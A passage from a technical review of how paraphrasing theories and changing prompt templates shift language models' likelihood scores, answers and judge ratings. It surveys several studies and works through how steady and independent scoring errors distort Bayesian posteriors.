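| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
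| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

For a probability near 50%, a change of 0.16 nats is about 4 percentage points, and a change of 0.64 nats is about 15. Noise was higher for six of the seven models when the prompt described the evidence only in words. Theories in ordinary language are often similarly vague, so the fourth column is probably more relevant to them.

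These figures describe noise in a residual computed from several answers. If the five answers for the textile plant vary independently and by the same amount in log-odds, the residual is about 1.34 times as noisy as a single answer, so the table's range of 0.16 to 0.64 would correspond to roughly 0.12 to 0.48 per answer. If the answers move together, most of the shift can cancel out of the residual. For example, suppose that "How likely is it that" raises every answer about the plant's closure by 0.3 nats, both the direct one and the two that depend on the *Gazette*. The direct estimate rises by 0.3 and the indirect one by 0.28, so the residual changes by only 0.02.

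The noise also includes ordinary randomness, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. Potash sent each wording of a question only once, so the study can't separate this randomness from the effect of rewording. The changes in wording were also slight. They altered how the question began but not the event or the records, whereas restating a theory changes the description of the world that the model has to reason about. The noise figures could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of how far rewording a theory moves its score.

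Models with similar noise can differ in their persistent residual. GLM and Gemini had the same average absolute residual, 0.26, and nearly the same noise, but GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's scattered around nonzero values that varied by item. Four models had a persistent residual whose interval excluded zero. In all four, the residual was not mainly a tendency to answer too high or too low across items, so subtracting a constant would not remove it.

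A persistent residual measures disagreement among a model's own answers, so a model that is consistently wrong can have no persistent residual. Within every model, however, instances with larger residuals also tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When Potash compared the three wordings of the same question, the wording that led the model to reason longer did not produce noticeably more or less coherent answers.

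### Right and wrong answers

Most studies of paraphrasing count correct answers and do not record probabilities. These counts are a poor measure of how far rewording moves a score, because an answer changes only when the score crosses a threshold. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the log-odds drop by 2.1 nats, but the model still answers correctly. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer, although the log-odds drop by only 0.08 nats.

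*How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) is the most careful of these studies and one of the older ones. It introduced ParaNLU, a set of 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. A quarter of the problems are *abductive*, meaning that the model reads two observations and chooses the more plausible explanation. In one, George decides to buy a TV and things turn out just as he'd hoped. The candidate explanations are that the TV had a cracked screen and that George unpacked it and put it where he wanted it. Rewording these explanations while keeping the observations fixed is close to rewording a small theory.

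The rest are *defeasible* problems, in which the model judges whether new information makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, a man is standing in front of a cashier at a grocery store, and the conclusion is that he is smiling. Learning that he got a discount makes this more likely.

One author checked every paraphrase, and three other people checked a sample of 100, with high agreement. A paraphrase had to keep the problem's correct answer and fit the same situation, but it didn't have to mean exactly the same thing. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" was accepted as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount", although a person can get a discount without a coupon. A model that changes its answer between the two has made an error, because the correct answer is the same, but a slight change in its probability may not be an error.

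Srikanth and colleagues define *paraphrastic consistency* as the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

consistency = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 E[θ(1 − θ)]

where E is the average over problems. Suppose a model answers 80% of all paraphrases correctly. If it gets every paraphrase right for 80% of the problems and every one wrong for the rest, its consistency is 1. If it gets four out of five right for every problem, its consistency is 0.68. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two models.

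The formula also gives the share of variation in correctness that comes from phrasing, because E[θ(1 − θ)] is the average variance within a problem. A model with 80% accuracy and a consistency of 0.9 has a within-problem variance of 0.05 and a total variance of 0.16, so phrasing accounts for 31% of the variation.

The most accurate model in the study, RoBERTa, had a consistency of about 0.9, meaning that it was right on one paraphrase and wrong on the other in about one in ten random pairs. Consistency rose with the amount of pretraining text. RoBERTa is far smaller and older than current models, so its figure is mainly of historical interest, but the measure applies to any model.

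Measured consistency also depends on whether people or models write the paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues had two models generate another 7,295 paraphrases and checked them to the same standard. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human ones. The human paraphrases varied more in vocabulary and sentence structure, while models tend to choose common phrasings when they paraphrase. A test that uses only generated paraphrases may therefore underestimate how much scores move when people restate a theory in their own words.

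More recent results with generated paraphrases differ. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) reworded about 600 questions from ARC, a set of grade-school science exams, and left the answer options unchanged. Two models with 7 billion parameters took turns, one rewording the questions and the other answering them. Accuracy fell by 0.06 to 0.10. Mistral 7B had the largest drop, from 0.84 to 0.74, on the easier questions.

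Some of that drop probably comes from bad paraphrases. Navarro Carranza found that the rewording model had sometimes added or left out information, despite automatic checks. But the share of questions on which the outcome changed was larger than the fall in accuracy, because some wrong answers became right after rewording.

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, found only minor differences in accuracy between template-generated problems and versions reworded in more natural language. The models had to produce hypotheses that explain observations about invented categories. For example, if Amy, Jerry and Pamela are all "dalpists" and all three are "rainy", the simplest hypothesis is that dalpists are rainy. GPT-4o did the rewording. Sun and Saparov checked 200 rewrites by hand and revised the instructions until none changed the problem.

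Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Sun and Saparov controlled the meaning of their paraphrases more closely, and most of their models were much larger. Their invented categories also leave little for a model to recall from its training data. Navarro Carranza suggests that models may have seen some ARC questions in their original wording, and rewording would remove that advantage. Sun and Saparov's accuracy figures are averages, so changes in opposite directions on individual problems could cancel out. They also reworded the whole problem and scored hypotheses that the model wrote. Testing how wording affects a hypothesis's score would require keeping the problem fixed and wording someone else's hypothesis in several ways.

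*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models agreed or disagreed with statements from political questionnaires. Some paraphrases reversed the model's answer. Larger models were generally steadier but still sensitive to wording. Agreement with a political statement is partly a matter of values, so these results apply less well to scientific theories than the results on reasoning problems do.

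### Likelihood scores

A direct test of likelihood scores would keep the data and the template fixed, prompt the model with several wordings checked to state the same theory, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the data. The coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues came close to this design, but they varied the stated bias rather than its wording.

Perhaps the closest published result is in Dixon's *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), which works in the opposite direction, from data to hypotheses. Dixon gives the model a prompt describing some evidence and uses its token probabilities to calculate how likely it is to continue with each phrase on a fixed list, such as "urgent review" or "routine follow-up". Dixon then adds up the probabilities of phrases that stand for the same state of the world, and converts the totals into a posterior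 using a correction fitted on 240 scenarios with known answers.

Dixon rewrote the prompts for 24 scenarios in two ways that preserved the information. The results were largely stable under paraphrase, but changing the order of the evidence had a material effect. Dixon found less sensitivity to wording than most of the other evidence shows, and tested small OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025. The method, like a likelihood score, always scores the same strings, so differences in how those strings are worded cannot affect the results.

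However, the correction also shrinks shifts caused by wording. In the fitted relationship, the log-ratios of the phrase probabilities moved at least 1.8 times as far as those of the true posterior. Converting back divides any shift in the phrase log-ratios by at least that factor, so the posterior can look stable even when the raw shift was nearly twice as large. The test was also small, and Dixon reworded how the evidence was presented but kept the same phrases for the hypotheses.

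The indirect evidence is enough to reject the assumption that equivalent wordings get equal likelihood scores, since models of several sizes and generations have given different answers to equivalent texts. But we can't tell from it how large the differences in score are. The differences of tens of nats found for strings don't carry over, because a likelihood score doesn't include the probability of the theory's own tokens. Potash's differences of a few tenths of a nat come from models that could reason before answering, which a model can't do when its probability for the data is read off directly. The data may also contain many tokens, and small shifts on each could add up or cancel.

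Measuring the shift directly would take fairly little compute with an open model. Token probabilities for a fixed prompt are nearly identical across runs, so the randomness that complicates Potash's noise estimates would largely disappear. With ten checked wordings for each of two rival theories, an experimenter could compute 100 log-likelihood ratios from the same data. The spread of these ratios, in nats, would measure how much wording affects the comparison between the theories. The experiment would need several sets of data because, as in the coin example, a wording effect can appear in one set but not in another.

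## How far do scores move when only the prompt template changes?

In small open models, changing only the template can shift the log-probability of a response by several nats. The final answers of stronger models change much less, but inference with likelihood scores uses the probabilities, so stable answers don't guarantee reliable inference.

### Equivalent formats

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a program that measures how much accuracy depends on layout alone. It uses a grammar in which a prompt format is a series of fields such as "Passage: <text>", each with a label, a separator and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the capitalization of the labels, the separators, the spacing between fields and the numbering of list items, but not the wording of the labels, so all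 the formats it derives from one original should mean the same thing.

Here are two equivalent formats, with the accuracy of LLaMA-2 7B under each:

```
Accuracy 4.3%           Accuracy 82.6%

passage:<text>          passage <text>
 answer:<text>           answer <text>
```

The templates differ only in the two colons. The task was to classify the stereotype in a short passage as one of gender, profession, race or religion. The model saw one solved example, and its answer was the label it gave the highest probability. Random guessing among four labels would be right about 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 4.3% suggests that the colons made the model favor a label that was rarely correct, regardless of the passage.

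Testing every format on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread searches for the best and worst formats. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. In each round it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore get most of the testing. FormatSpread uses half its evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. The gap in accuracy between the two is the *spread*.

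Across 53 classification tasks, each tested with ten random formats, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread for LLaMA-2 13B was 76 points. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Spread tends to grow with the number of formats tested. If ten accuracies are roughly normally distributed, their range is about three standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5. Someone who picks one format without testing it usually risks losing a few points of accuracy, but far more on some tasks.

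Sclar and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing a good format. Changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61% to 71% on one task, but changing them to capitals raised it from 37% to 44% on another. When they made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. A format that suited one model also did not reliably suit another.

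### Shifts in log-probability

Accuracy shows only whether the top answer changed. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure how the log-probability of a fixed response changes between prompts with the same intent. For N such prompts, the index is

ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) |log (p(yⱼ | xᵢ) / p(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

where xᵢ and xⱼ are prompts, yⱼ is the response that the model generates for xⱼ, and Lⱼ is the number of tokens in that response. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the questions in a dataset. With natural logarithms, it is in nats per token.

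Suppose two templates ask a model to predict the next flip of a coin, and it answers "heads" to both, with probability 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other. The sum has two nonzero terms, each |ln(0.6/0.9)| ≈ 0.41. Dividing their total by 2 × 1 gives ψ ≈ 0.41, even though the model gives the same answer to both templates.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each question had 20 alternative templates, based on the FormatSpread grammar, and 20 paraphrases written by GPT-3.5. These are some of the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a solved example in the prompt:

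| Model | Templates, no example | Templates, one example | Paraphrases, no example | Paraphrases, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.46 | 1.39 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Templates mattered far more than paraphrases on these questions. But paraphrases usually mattered more on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. For example, the Alpaca figures for Llama-2 7B were 0.20 for templates and 0.25 for paraphrases.

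The lower template figure on Alpaca is misleading if you need a likelihood score, because POSIX averages over tokens, while a log-likelihood sums over them. The responses had 5 tokens on MMLU and 30 on Alpaca. Multiplying the POSIX figures by response length gives a template shift of about 6 nats per response for Llama-2 7B on both datasets, compared with only 0.52 nats of evidence from the four coin flips.

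POSIX probably overstates the shift for real data. The model produced each response under one of the prompts, so the response is likely to have a high probability under that prompt and a lower one under the others. Nobody selects experimental data that way. A template can also change the form of a correct answer. For example, the FormatSpread grammar allows one template to number the options with letters and another with Roman numerals, so "B" should be likely after the first and unlikely after the second.

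Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, avoid the selection problem by always scoring the correct answer. They tested eleven open models with at most 4 billion parameters. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science exams, the correct answer's log-probability shifted by an average of 2.49 nats between prompts with the same meaning, a factor of 12 in probability. Some of this shift may be legitimate, because several of their templates stop after the last option, with no "Answer:" prompting for a letter, so the model could reasonably continue with something else.

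Liu and Chu explain the shift through the model's internal state h, the vector from which it predicts the next token. For a small change Δh in that state, the change in log-probability has an approximate upper limit:

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ₕ log p‖ × ‖Δh‖

The first factor measures how strongly the log-probability responds to changes in h, and the second is the distance between the states for the two prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, this distance grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier whose middle layers moved images of the same class closer together. But they rescaled the image vectors to equal length and not the language model's states, so the two sets of distances are not directly comparable. The actual shift can also be small even when the limit is high.

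Their intervention provides stronger evidence. They copied the model's internal state for one prompt into its computation for the other and let it continue. For Qwen1.5 4B, this reduced the average shift from 2.49 nats to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 three quarters of the way through. Differences in the internal state therefore cause part of the shift, and much of it arises after the early layers.

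Liu and Chu also found that, for nine of the eleven models, the template explained more of the variation in the answer's logit than the question did. Some of that variation may have no effect on a score, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### Model size, instruction tuning and examples

Chatterjee and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably less sensitive to prompt changes. OLMo 7B was more sensitive than OLMo 1B on MMLU, and Llama-2 13B was not consistently less sensitive than the 7B version. Instruction tuning made Llama-2 7B less sensitive to template changes on MMLU but raised its sensitivity to paraphrase on Alpaca from 0.25 to 0.66. Adding one solved example to the prompt almost always reduced sensitivity, and further examples added little. Mistral 7B Instruct was an exception, as its sensitivity to template changes barely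 fell.

The kind of tuning seems to affect how sensitive a model is to templates. When Chatterjee and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on FLAN, a collection with many multiple-choice questions in varied templates, its template sensitivity on MMLU fell from 1.12 to 0.23. The chat version's figure was 0.81. This suggests that training on many layouts can make a model less sensitive to them, at least for tasks like those in its training.

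In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached more favorable conclusions about model size and instruction tuning. They tested 50 open models with five templates that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. Within each model family, larger models were steadier, and almost all instruction-tuned models were steadier than their base versions. Including solved examples in the prompt helped here too. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, were less steady than models that use all of it.

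Qin and colleagues masked words in the question and options, recorded the log-odds of the correct answer each time, and split the log-odds into contributions from single words and combinations of words. On a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one. The joint contribution of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

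Their index divides the change in each contribution by its average size under the two templates, so it can range from 0 to 2. It was 1.27 for the steadiest model, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, and 1.75 for the least steady, Mistral 7B. Most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the final answer stayed the same.

Such changes don't necessarily move the score, because a rise in one contribution can offset a fall in another. The method can also magnify small shifts in log-odds. In its basic form, it calculates the joint contribution of four words by adding and subtracting 16 log-odds. If each of these shifts independently by 0.1 nats, the contribution typically shifts by 0.4 nats. This may partly explain why combinations of many words were the least stable.

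The two studies may disagree about instruction tuning because they treat confidence differently. An instruction-tuned model often concentrates its probability on a few responses, so the log-probability of a response written for another prompt can fall by many nats. POSIX counts the full drop, while Qin and colleagues rescale the contributions before comparing them, which removes differences in overall size. The drop in nats matters for likelihood scores, so POSIX is the more relevant measure, although its study used fewer and older models.

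### Are the shifts an artifact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. On multiple-choice questions, they scored the open models in two ways. Log-likelihood scoring took the option with the highest probability as the answer. In the other method, the model wrote a response and a second model judged whether it matched the correct answer.

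Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a model judged the written answers instead, accuracy averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Using a model as judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more consistent, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

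Changing the template can change which answer log-likelihood scoring picks, even when the model would write the same answer. In an invented example, the right answer is B. After one template, the model gives the next token "B" a probability of 0.9 and "C" 0.08. After another template it is about to write a full sentence, so it gives "The" 0.99, "B" 0.004 and "C" 0.006. Log-likelihood scoring picks B after the first template and C after the second. But the full sentence may well be "The correct answer is B", and a judge would then accept both responses.

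This helps someone who wants answers, but not someone who needs the probability of a fixed piece of data, because the log-probability of "B" has still fallen by 5.4 nats. Dividing by the total probability of "B" and "C" removes the effect of the sentence opening, but the log-odds of B against C still move from 2.4 to −0.4. A judge can't correct that number, because a judge assesses what the model writes and a likelihood score involves no writing. The experimenter could ask the model to state the likelihood instead, but stated probabilities also vary with rewording, typically by a few tenths of a nat in the current models that Potash tested.

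Even for answers, the averages hide some changes. Hua and colleagues had people check responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of questions across all six benchmarks. The share was 86% for ARC-Challenge but only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test. The open models' ranking on GPQA Diamond was also still fairly unstable when a judge scored the responses, with a correlation of 0.50.

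Tests of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly support the view that answers are stable across prompts. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt only asked for the answer, one described an expert and a method for solving the question, and one required a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% under the three prompts, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. When scores are this close to the maximum, changing the prompt can make little difference.

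The weaker models' scores had more room to change. On a separate set of 77 questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 53% to 70% depending on the prompt. On the 1,037 questions, its accuracy stayed between 62% and 63%, so the apparent effect was probably chance. Small template studies can produce similar spurious effects.

*CombEval* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on counting problems. It pairs problems from a fixed template with natural-language rewrites that a solver has checked for equivalence. Every model had similar accuracy on the two versions. But for DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and a Gemini 3 Flash model, the share of problems solved in both versions was clearly lower than the accuracy on either version, so they solved some problems in only one version. The strongest models were more consistent. Neither this test nor Ku's recorded the probabilities the models assigned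 to their answers.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

A model that judges answers also has its own prompt. Hua and colleagues found that two judging models gave nearly identical results and that people's verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, but they did not report rewording the judge's instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judging models with an original prompt and four rewordings for each task.

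Fleiss' κ measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Repeating the same prompt gave a κ of 0.89. Between the five wordings, κ averaged 0.40 across tasks and models. Human annotators who received the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

Some rewordings may have changed the task. In one pair, one prompt had the judge decide whether a response was "understandable", and the other whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". A convoluted response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful judge could answer the two questions differently. People rated the prompt pairs as highly but not perfectly equivalent, at 76 out of 100 on average. The average Fleiss' κ for ratings from 1 to 10 was only 0.28, but κ is a strict measure on long scales because its standard form treats ratings of 7 and 8 as no closer than 1 and 10.

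Agreement was better on groundedness, the task most like checking a theory against data, which asks whether an answer follows from the evidence provided. There κ averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. For correctness against a known answer, κ ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for gpt-oss-120B. A judge can therefore be dependable on a well-defined question, but this has to be checked for each model and task.

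The errors did not always average out. Subasic and colleagues used the judges to rank four models by the correctness of their answers on SQuAD v2, a reading test. Rewording the judge's prompt changed 43% of the rank positions on that test, but none on one set of dialogue ratings.

Subasic and colleagues suggest that newer models have the same problem, but their evidence is weak. They found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o agreed well on objective tasks (κ = 0.82) and poorly on summaries (κ = 0.25). Agreement between two models does not show whether either is consistent across wordings.

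### Stable rankings and unstable scores

One recent result seems to show that a likelihood-based measure can be robust. *DiffScore* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) rates a text by how easily a masked diffusion model can reconstruct hidden words in it, using the text on both sides of each gap. To rate a summary, the model is given the source document and predicts hidden words in the summary. The score is the average log-probability of those words.

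Lai and colleagues tried seven templates. One simply introduces a document and its summary, while another tells the model that it is an expert evaluator. For each template, they computed the rank correlation between the scores and human ratings of the summaries. The correlations for coherence ranged from 0.38 to 0.44. For each of four aspects of quality, the standard deviation of the correlations across templates was between 0.010 and 0.022.

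But a rank correlation, like an AUC, can stay the same while every score changes. It can also stay almost the same when scores shift by small amounts that vary from summary to summary. In the judge study, for example, many individual ratings changed across the five prompts, but the prompts' correlations with human ratings differed by at most about 0.02. The DiffScore result also comes from a different kind of model than the left-to-right models behind most hypothesis scores.

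A shift in log-likelihood that is the same for all theories also cancels in Bayes' rule, but an uneven shift can change which theory the data favor. Suppose a template lowers the log-likelihood of the four coin flips by 1 nat under the biased-coin theory and by 0.4 nats under the fair-coin theory. The biased-coin theory's advantage then falls from 0.52 nats to −0.08, so the data slightly favor the fair coin.

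The part of the shift that differs between theories is therefore the important part, and none of these studies measured it. Scoring an empty input, as some correction methods do, can estimate only the part that a template adds regardless of content. Liu and Chu found shifts of similar size for correct and incorrect options, as a shift common to all options would produce. But they compared absolute values, so options that moved equally far in opposite directions would give the same result.

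## What does a shift in score do to the posterior?

Adding b nats to one theory's log score multiplies its posterior odds against every rival by eᵇ. For two theories A and B, with the shift on A, Bayes' rule gives

p(A | D) / p(B | D) = eᵇ × [p(A) p(D | A)] / [p(B) p(D | B)]

A shift in score has the same effect on the posterior whether it enters through the prior or the likelihood. Suppose the true log-odds of A over B are 1, so A has a probability of 0.73. A wording that lowers A's score by 2 nats changes the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 0.27. If the true log-odds were 6, the same shift would only lower A's probability from 0.998 to 0.982.

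With more than two theories, adding b nats to one theory's score changes its probability from p to p eᵇ / (1 − p + p eᵇ) and scales the probabilities of all the others by a common factor. For example, a shift of 2 nats raises a theory's probability from 1% to 7%.

Searching through many theories makes this worse, because the search tends to pick theories whose wording raises their scores. Suppose 100 theories should each get a probability of 1%, but wording shifts their log scores by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The largest of the 100 shifts averages about 2.5 nats, so the theory with that shift gets roughly 7%, about twelve times as much as a theory with no shift.

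### Which errors fade as data accumulate

After n data points, the computed log-odds of A over B are

λ + a + n t + (ε₁ + … + εₙ) − n d

where λ is the correct prior log-odds, a is a one-off error in the prior, and t is the average true evidence for A per data point. Each εᵢ is an independent error with standard deviation s, and d is a steady error against A that recurs at every point.

A one-off error shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, which enough evidence eventually outweighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a blood test that detects 99% of HIV infections and wrongly flags 5% of uninfected people. After one positive result, the probability of infection is 69% for a patient from a group with an infection rate of 10%, but only 2% if the rate is 0.1%. After four positive results, if the tests err independently, the probability is over 99.9%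 for the first patient and 99.4% for the second. Their log-odds still differ by the original 4.7 nats, but the four results have added 12 nats to each.

Offsetting a shift in score takes more data when the prior is a string probability. If each data point provides 0.04 nats of evidence, a shift of 2 nats takes 50 points to offset. The gap of about 27 nats estimated earlier between the easiest and hardest wordings of a 20-token sentence would take about 675 points.

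Independent errors partly cancel. Their variances add, so their sum has a standard deviation of s√n, while the true evidence grows as n t. A steady error also grows in proportion to n, so it never falls behind. If d is greater than t, each new data point moves the log-odds further towards the wrong theory. With equal priors, t = 0.04, s = 0.3 and d = 0.05, the amounts in nats are:

| Data points | True evidence | Typical independent error | Steady error | Correct probability of A | Probability with the steady error |
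|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 9.5 | 50 | almost 1 | 0.00005 |

At 100 data points, the steady error reverses the ranking, though an independent error of typical size could still restore it. At 1,000 points, the posterior puts almost all its probability on the wrong theory. Both error sizes fall within the ranges Potash found, but those ranges are for stated probabilities, not for likelihood scores per data point.

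Independent errors also make the posterior overconfident. When two theories make similar predictions, chance variation in the data gives the evidence a standard deviation of about √(2t) per point, which is 0.28 nats here and almost as large as s. Bayes' rule accounts for this variation but not for errors in the scores. If both the variation and the errors are normally distributed, the correct log-odds are 2t / (2t + s²), or 0.47, times the computed ones, so a computed probability of 98% should be about 87%. More data makes the ranking reliable but doesn't change this factor.

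Steady errors are likely whenever the same wording precedes every data point. Take a coin that really lands on heads 75% of the time, and compare two theories:

- The coin lands on tails 25% of the time.
- The coin lands on heads 62% of the time.

The first theory is true, and each flip gives 0.038 nats of evidence for it on average. Suppose, as in the earlier example of shared words, that mentioning an outcome adds 0.2 nats to its log-odds. The average evidence then falls to 0.013 nats per flip. If the effect is 0.4 nats, the average becomes −0.012 nats per flip, and after 1,000 flips the false theory leads by about 12 nats.

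A similar problem in statistics is misspecification, in which none of the available models matches the data exactly. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, compare the hypothesis that a probability is exactly 0.5 with the alternative that it is anywhere from 0 to 1. In their example the first hypothesis is true, but the data are slightly corrupted and look as if the probability were 0.51. The posterior favors the true hypothesis at first, then shifts to the alternative as data accumulate. By their formula, if 51% of the outcomes are successes, the switch comes after about 24,000 trials, even though the error is only 0.0002 nats per trial.

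Their remedy assumes that the observed data are close to the ideal data but not identical to them. In practice this means *tempering* the likelihood, or raising it to a power below one. In the example, tempering replaces n with

αₙ = 1 / (1/n + 1/α)

where α depends on how much corruption the analyst expects. For corruption of about 2 percentage points, α is 1,250, so any number of trials counts as at most 1,250. The posterior then keeps favoring 0.5 when the data look like 0.51, but abandons it for data that look like 0.56. The price is that the posterior never becomes certain, even if the data turn out to be clean.

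Tempering reduces the effect of a steady wording error but doesn't remove it, because it shrinks the true evidence and the error together. With α = 100, the 1,000 data points in the table would count as 91, and the log-odds would be −0.9 instead of −10. The wrong theory would still lead, with a probability of 71%. Tempering works better in Miller and Dunson's example because the vague alternative spreads its predictions over every possible value, which puts it at a disadvantage from the start. When two theories are equally precise, neither has that disadvantage.

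### Does it help that only ratios matter?

*Language and Experience* defends its likelihood scores for video-game advice on the ground that inference needs only relative ones. To see how far this defence reaches, split the log score of a message L, given a wording w of theory T, into three parts:

log p(L | w) = c(L) + ℓ(L, T) + b(L, w)

The score has three parts: c(L), which is how probable the message is regardless of the theory; the real evidence; and the effect of the wording. Subtracting one theory's score from another's removes c(L) but leaves the difference between their wording effects.

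A shift in score that is the same for every theory cancels in the posterior, even if it is large. One player in the experiments wrote "toget" for "to get", which probably makes the message less likely under every theory by a similar amount. Other shifts affect some theories more than others. Suppose the advice is "yellow kills you", and the prompt describes the rule either as "Yellow objects will kill you if you touch them" or as "Contact with yellow objects is fatal". The first description shares more words with the advice and may score higher for that reason. If the prompt uses it for one theory and describes a rival theory's different rule in words unlike the advice, part of the gap between their scores comes from vocabulary.

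Several features of the system keep this problem small. Its theories are programs, and the prompt describes all of them in the same stock phrases. The search changes one rule at a time and compares the new theory with the old one, so the two descriptions are mostly identical. The system uses the language model only for the advice. For evidence from the game itself, it runs each candidate program 20 times from the same state and counts how often the observed event occurs, so wording doesn't affect that likelihood.

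Each player receives only one message per game, so an error in the message's score shifts the posterior once, and later experience can outweigh it. The shift may not be small, because per-token errors add up over the whole message. An error of 0.05 nats per token comes to 4 nats over 80 tokens.

To outweigh an error, relevant data must also keep arriving, and in a game the player's beliefs affect which data arrive. In one game, a human player and a model player were both falsely warned that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided green blocks completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. The cause was bad advice, but a wording shift that made green blocks look deadly could have the same effect, because an agent that avoids them doesn't learn that they are harmless.

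A version of the model that used the advice only through its likelihood learned faster than one without advice, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the language scores carry information about the rules on average, but it doesn't show how far the scores would move if the same rules were described differently. A system whose theories are free-form English sentences would lack most of the protections above.

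The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two scientists who accept the same sentences as statements of a theory but assign them opposite likelihoods. It concludes that the scientists hold different theories, and that widespread disagreement of this kind would ruin the objectivity of a science. A model makes the reverse mistake when it assigns different likelihoods to two wordings of one theory, because the wordings are then treated as separate theories in inference.

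### Counting wordings as theories

A theory could gain weight by appearing on the list more often, even if every wording received a correct likelihood. If a list contains ten wordings of theory A and one of theory B, and every entry gets the same prior, A starts with a prior of 10/11. Its log-odds are ln 10, or 2.3 nats, higher than if the two theories had started equal.

Statisticians have studied this problem in regression, where the hypotheses are models rather than sentences. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, considers a set of predictors in which the first is unrelated to the rest, and the rest are near-copies of one another. Ten predictors give 1,024 models, one for each subset, but only four distinct options: no predictors, the first alone, one or more of the copies, or the first with one or more copies. A uniform prior over models gives the first two options about 0.1% each and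 the last two 49.9% each. Adding more copies pushes the prior probability of the model with only the first predictor toward zero, even if that model is true.

Comparing models in pairs would not reveal the problem. George points out that adding duplicates lowers every model's posterior probability but leaves the odds between any two models unchanged. The same holds for sentences, so the odds between one wording of A and one wording of B will look correct even though A's total is ten times too large.

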